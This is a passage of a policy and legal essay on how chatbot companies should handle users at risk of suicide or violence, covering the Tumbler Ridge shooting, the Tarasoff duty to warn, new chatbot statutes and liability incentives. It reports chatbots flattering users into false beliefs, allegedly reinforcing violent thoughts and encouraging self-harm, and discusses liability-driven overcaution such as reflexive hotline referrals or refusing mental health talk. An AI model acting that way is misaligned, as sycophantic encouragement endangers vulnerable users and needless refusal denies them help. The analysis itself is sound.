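
A reply could also point out the pattern, for example that the chatbot has taken a man's side against his wife every night for a week after hearing only his version. This gives him a reason to trust its agreement less. But in simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users could still spiral into false beliefs even when they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic. Someone who is already paranoid may decide the warning is part of a plot against them. Researchers don't seem to have tested this kind of reply on people in danger.

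The evidence for crisis lines is better, though it concerns the calls and not a chatbot's suggestion to make one. In a 2007 study of suicidal callers to eight American crisis services, Madelyn Gould and colleagues found that callers were less suicidal by the end of the call. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have improved anyway. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that offering a crisis line number at the first mention of distress can cause shame and deepen hopelessness. It can also frustrate people who already know the number. Crisis volunteers ask and persuade before they refer, and a chatbot that immediately gives the number skips the first two steps.

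Repeatedly recommending professional help may achieve little. OpenAI says ChatGPT did so more than 500 times with Van Rootselaar, and it makes a similar claim about Adam Raine. After the first few referrals fail, the system should try something else.

Restarting the conversation removes the earlier turns from the model's input. Because safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, a restart should help, provided the software carries over a note about the danger. Without one, the chatbot would start over with a suicidal user and have no record of the risk.

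Ending the conversation is riskier because the user may feel rejected. Miers and Yeh think it can worsen the user's distress, much as giving a hotline number at the wrong time can. Anthropic lets some Claude models end abusive conversations, but tells them not to when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

### Bringing in other people

A human reviewer may recognise that software has misread a joke or a plot for a novel. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban an account, and the company might tell the police about an imminent threat. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

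Flagging a conversation also achieves nothing if nobody acts on the flag. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) discusses a lawsuit over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, who had what his father calls a romantic relationship with Google's Gemini. The father alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it.

Another option is to alert someone the user has chosen in advance. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. An alert to one of them would have ended that secrecy. The user agrees to this while well, which answers much of the privacy objection. Lior suggests it even for adults. Since September 2025, OpenAI has offered alerts to parents who link their accounts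 to a teenager's.

Some users won't choose a contact, though, and others may stop confiding in the chatbot once they know it can alert someone. A contact can also be in danger. Van Rootselaar killed her mother before she went to the school, and Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his. A company that detects violent thoughts about a relative shouldn't send that relative the same gentle message it would send about a suicidal user.

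Calling the police has the largest possible benefit and the largest drawbacks. In August 2025 OpenAI said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Miers and Yeh add that fear of the police already keeps some people from calling crisis lines, although the American 988 line treats police involvement as a last resort. When a user threatens somebody else, the company has to override the user's privacy sooner, because the potential victim never accepted the risk.

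### The account OpenAI closed in June 2025

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself. Two of the victims were relatives, and most of the others were pupils at her former school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed the account. Its staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided not to. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police released her name (CFJC Today, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026).

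In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI said it hadn't seen "credible and imminent planning" in the first account. A requirement of imminence causes the same trouble here as in the law of incitement. It suits a threat someone makes minutes before an attack, but a person who talks about violence for months may never say when they plan to attack.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria to allow for a user who "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of an attack, according to the letter quoted by Global News. Under the new rule, OpenAI would have reported the account it closed in June. The company said it had made the change "several months" before it wrote the letter in February, so it seems to have had the looser rule before the shooting without applying it to old cases. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports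 that Solomon asked Sam Altman to review every message the company had flagged in the past year. According to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*, Solomon and Altman also discussed bringing Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts into the review of high-risk cases.

OpenAI and the plaintiffs suing it dispute who made the decision in June. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints that people present at the shooting filed in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the public relations team, under Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that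 public relations played any part. The government of British Columbia is also suing. It alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

If the investigators did recommend a report, a better monitor would have made no difference in June, because the software had already found the account and trained people had understood the danger. The failure came afterwards, when someone had to decide what to do.

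The plaintiffs also blame the chatbot's replies. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a complaint from April alleging that OpenAI built GPT-4o to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts instead of challenging them. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that Mother Jones published what it said were extracts from the chats in September, without disclosing its sources. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times. That number supports the company's account of the chatbot's behavior, but it also makes it harder to argue that the danger was difficult to see, at least if many of the refusals concerned violence.

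No court has decided what the conversations show. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep them entirely secret. Bot Mutiny reports that she ordered the plaintiffs to publicly file the complaints that quote the conversations, with narrow redactions, and left the status of the complete logs to be decided later.

Nobody can be sure that a report would have prevented the attack. After the shooting, the RCMP said officers had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which were later returned to their owner. Learning about the chats might have led officers to take those concerns more seriously, or it might only have led to another visit.

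### Does a chatbot company have a therapist's duty?

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians alerted the campus police, who found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable victim.

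California later wrote the duty into a statute, and therapists can now meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that allow but don't require therapists to break confidence, and four that do neither.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that it has no such duty. A therapist examines one patient and has a professional relationship with him, whereas ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The therapist's duty also usually requires an identifiable victim. If Van Rootselaar described violent scenarios without naming a person or a school, OpenAI had nobody in particular to warn, though it could still have told the police. Lior points out that courts have disagreed about how closely the danger must relate to a particular victim, and that some ask only whether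 the harm was foreseeable.

She argues that the reason behind *Tarasoff* extends to AI companies because they too can know of a danger that other people can't see. Such a duty would let courts apply ordinary negligence law without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product. She would first limit the duty to conversations that automated systems have already flagged, and she considers OpenAI's case fairly straightforward because people at the company had also read the messages.

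Her argument about privacy is less convincing. She thinks a software company would face fewer obstacles to disclosing a threat than a therapist would, because therapists have a strict duty of confidentiality and companies have a weaker one. But people confide in chatbots partly because it feels private, and weak legal protection for those confidences isn't a good reason to expose them further.

Lior takes the other objections seriously. Even trained therapists predict violence badly, and a company's reviewers may have less training and see only text. With so many users and so much violent talk online, false reports would be common. A broad duty could also lead companies to watch everyone on behalf of governments, perhaps violating the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches. After the shooting, Geist argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that companies should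 have to disclose more about how they handle such cases rather than report more users.

The therapist's duty to warn may have done harm. In a 2014 article, *Doing Their Duty*, Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have concealed their intentions, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The figure is uncertain because other differences between the states could have affected it. Still, the mechanism is plausible for chatbots, since a user can switch to another one in a minute.

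The plaintiffs have another argument that doesn't depend on comparing OpenAI to a therapist. Michelle Carter had a duty to get help because she had created the danger herself. If ChatGPT's replies strengthened Van Rootselaar's plans, OpenAI could also have had a duty to act because its product contributed to the danger. Evidence of cumulative encouragement therefore matters even in a case about a failure to warn. A duty to call the police is also easier to accept when it is based on what the company's chatbot did rather than on a general duty to watch its customers.

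### Do the new statutes look at patterns?

California's Senate Bill 243 and New York's AI companion law are the first American statutes written for chatbots of this kind. Washington State passed its own in 2026. In Britain, the main rules are in the Online Safety Act. China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025.

| Rule | What triggers a duty | What the company has to do |
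|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service, under a protocol that also prevents the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content |
| New York, in force since November 2025 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Make reasonable efforts to detect this, and refer the user to a crisis service |
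| Washington, passed in 2026 | As above, and for minors also techniques that prolong an emotional relationship | Keep a similar protocol, and avoid those techniques |
| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal content, including encouragement of suicide | Reduce the risk of it and deal with it |
| China's December 2025 draft | Extreme emotion or dependence, or an explicit statement about suicide | Intervene; after an explicit statement, have a person take over and contact a guardian or emergency contact |

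The California and New York laws define a companion partly by its continuing relationship with the user, but a user's message triggers their main duty. A company could show Nora a hotline number at turn 3, leave the chatbot's other replies unchanged, and argue that it had followed the law. It might lose that argument in California, where the protocol must also cover what the chatbot produces, though none of the replies mentions suicide openly. Neither statute requires a company to detect threats against other people, so neither would have applied to Van Rootselaar's conversations about violence.

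New York also requires companies to remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they aren't talking to a person. This accounts for length only crudely, because the reminders depend on elapsed time and not on what anyone has written. Starting in July 2027, California will require companies to report annually how many crisis referrals they made. The Raine case shows that such a total provides little information.

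Washington's law comes closer to addressing the displacement of other advisers, because the techniques it bans for minors include encouraging isolation from family or friends. A regulator would usually need more than one message to prove such encouragement. The Chinese draft goes furthest, because it would require companies to assess users' dependence, which nobody can do from a single message. It is also the most intrusive, because companies would have to keep judging every user's emotional state.

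The British Act deals with individual pieces of content, although a course of conduct can amount to the offence of encouraging suicide. Because a bot has no mind, the Act takes the unusual approach of requiring the company to consider the mental state of the person who may be assumed to control the bot that produced the content. That won't help much if this person intended nothing. The Act also doesn't cover some chatbots that talk privately to one user, and in February 2026 the British government said it would close that gap.

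In Canada, where the Tumbler Ridge victims lived, there was no comparable rule. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for technology policy, blames Parliament for never specifying what AI companies must do when their systems detect dangerous behaviour. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to ministers by Owen and Hayes (2026), argued that a planned law on online harms should cover chatbots.

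### Could liability make chatbots worse?

Miers and Yeh think that laws like California's will hurt the people they are meant to protect. A company can't prevent every suicide, so if it may have to pay whenever a user dies, it will do whatever looks safest in court. Its chatbot will give the hotline number at any sign of sadness or refuse to discuss mental health at all. People who were getting some help will lose it, and they may move to services with less oversight.

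According to Miers and Yeh, more than a million people a week seek emotional support from general-purpose chatbots. They cite a study of more than 1,000 Replika users in which 30 people said the app had helped them avoid suicide. In a survey of people aged 12 to 21, 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those had found the advice helpful.

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* supports Miers and Yeh with an example from the early internet. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held that an online service could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards, which meant that a service that removed nothing would have been safer. Congress responded with Section 230, which protects online services from most claims over what their users post, even if they moderate. Techdirt,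 like Miers and Yeh, wants lawmakers to consider similar protection for chatbot companies that try to help people in distress.

The worry about incentives is reasonable, but the law doesn't require companies to prevent every death. SB 243 lets people sue over a violation that injured them, and a user's death doesn't by itself mean that a company with a sound protocol broke the law. Negligence law requires only reasonable care. Reciting a hotline number also isn't an obvious way to avoid liability, since OpenAI's hundred referrals haven't ended the Raine case.

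The test results don't fit the prediction well so far. OpenAI has faced more of these lawsuits than any other AI company, yet in the replay test GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm far more often than GPT-4o did. GPT-5.5 hasn't avoided the subject either, since it asked Liao and colleagues' 13-year-old character directly about self-harm. The lawsuits haven't prevented these improvements, whether or not they caused them.

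The benefits don't show that a product is safe, either. Techdirt concedes that the Replika figures are self-reported and several years old. Replika may have saved some of those 30 people, but most of its test conversations with Liao and colleagues' characters were seriously harmful. One Techdirt reader objected that a manufacturer whose product occasionally persuaded people to kill themselves would have to withdraw it, however useful others found it.

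Section 230 protects a service from liability for what other people write, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product, so the comparison is weak on the most important point. A narrower protection would work better. It could cover a company that looks for danger, offers help or reports a threat in good faith, but leave it liable if its chatbot encourages the user to act. This would remove most of the legal risk a company takes on by trying to prevent harm.

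### Is it safer not to look?

Monitoring can make a company more culpable. If it never examines its chatbot's conversations, it may be negligent when a user dies. If it finds a conversation in which the chatbot is talking someone into suicide and does nothing, it is reckless. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to examine as few conversations as possible. Lior thinks an overbroad duty could encourage this, but expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance when serious harm is already happening.

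In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court said that wilful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to deliberately avoid learning it. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The Court treated the company as if it had known about the rival's patent.

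Chatbot companies can easily meet the first part in general, because with so many users they can be practically certain that some are in danger at any moment. But the doctrine usually concerns a particular fact, such as whether Nora is in danger, and a company that doesn't read its users' conversations has no particular reason to suspect that she is. Families may therefore do better with a negligence claim. *Tarasoff* also covers what a therapist should have determined, so a similar duty on companies wouldn't reward them for keeping themselves ignorant.

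A company may have a good privacy reason not to look for dangerous patterns. Encrypting conversations so that even its own staff can't read them protects people who write about abuse, illness or a hostile government. That reason is much weaker if the company's software already searches old chats to personalise replies. A company that accepts this intrusion to make its product more attractive can hardly object on privacy grounds to software that checks whether the replies are dangerous. Privacy is a stronger reason to keep employees and the police out of a conversation than to leave a harmful reply uncorrected.

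Suppose one company monitors its chats and mishandles ten of the hundred dangerous ones, while a competitor doesn't monitor and misses all hundred. If courts blamed only the first company because it knew about its ten cases, they would encourage other companies not to monitor. They can avoid this by judging both companies against what a careful company would have done. The first would still have to answer for the ten cases, but its monitoring would count in its favour, and the second would have to explain why it didn't monitor.

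OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar's first account and chose not to report it, so the dispute is over whether that choice was reasonable. It says it didn't know about her second account, and it had a system for keeping banned users out, which she got around. OpenAI may still have been careless, because a company that bans someone over violent conversations has good reason to expect her to come back, but this doesn't look like wilful blindness.
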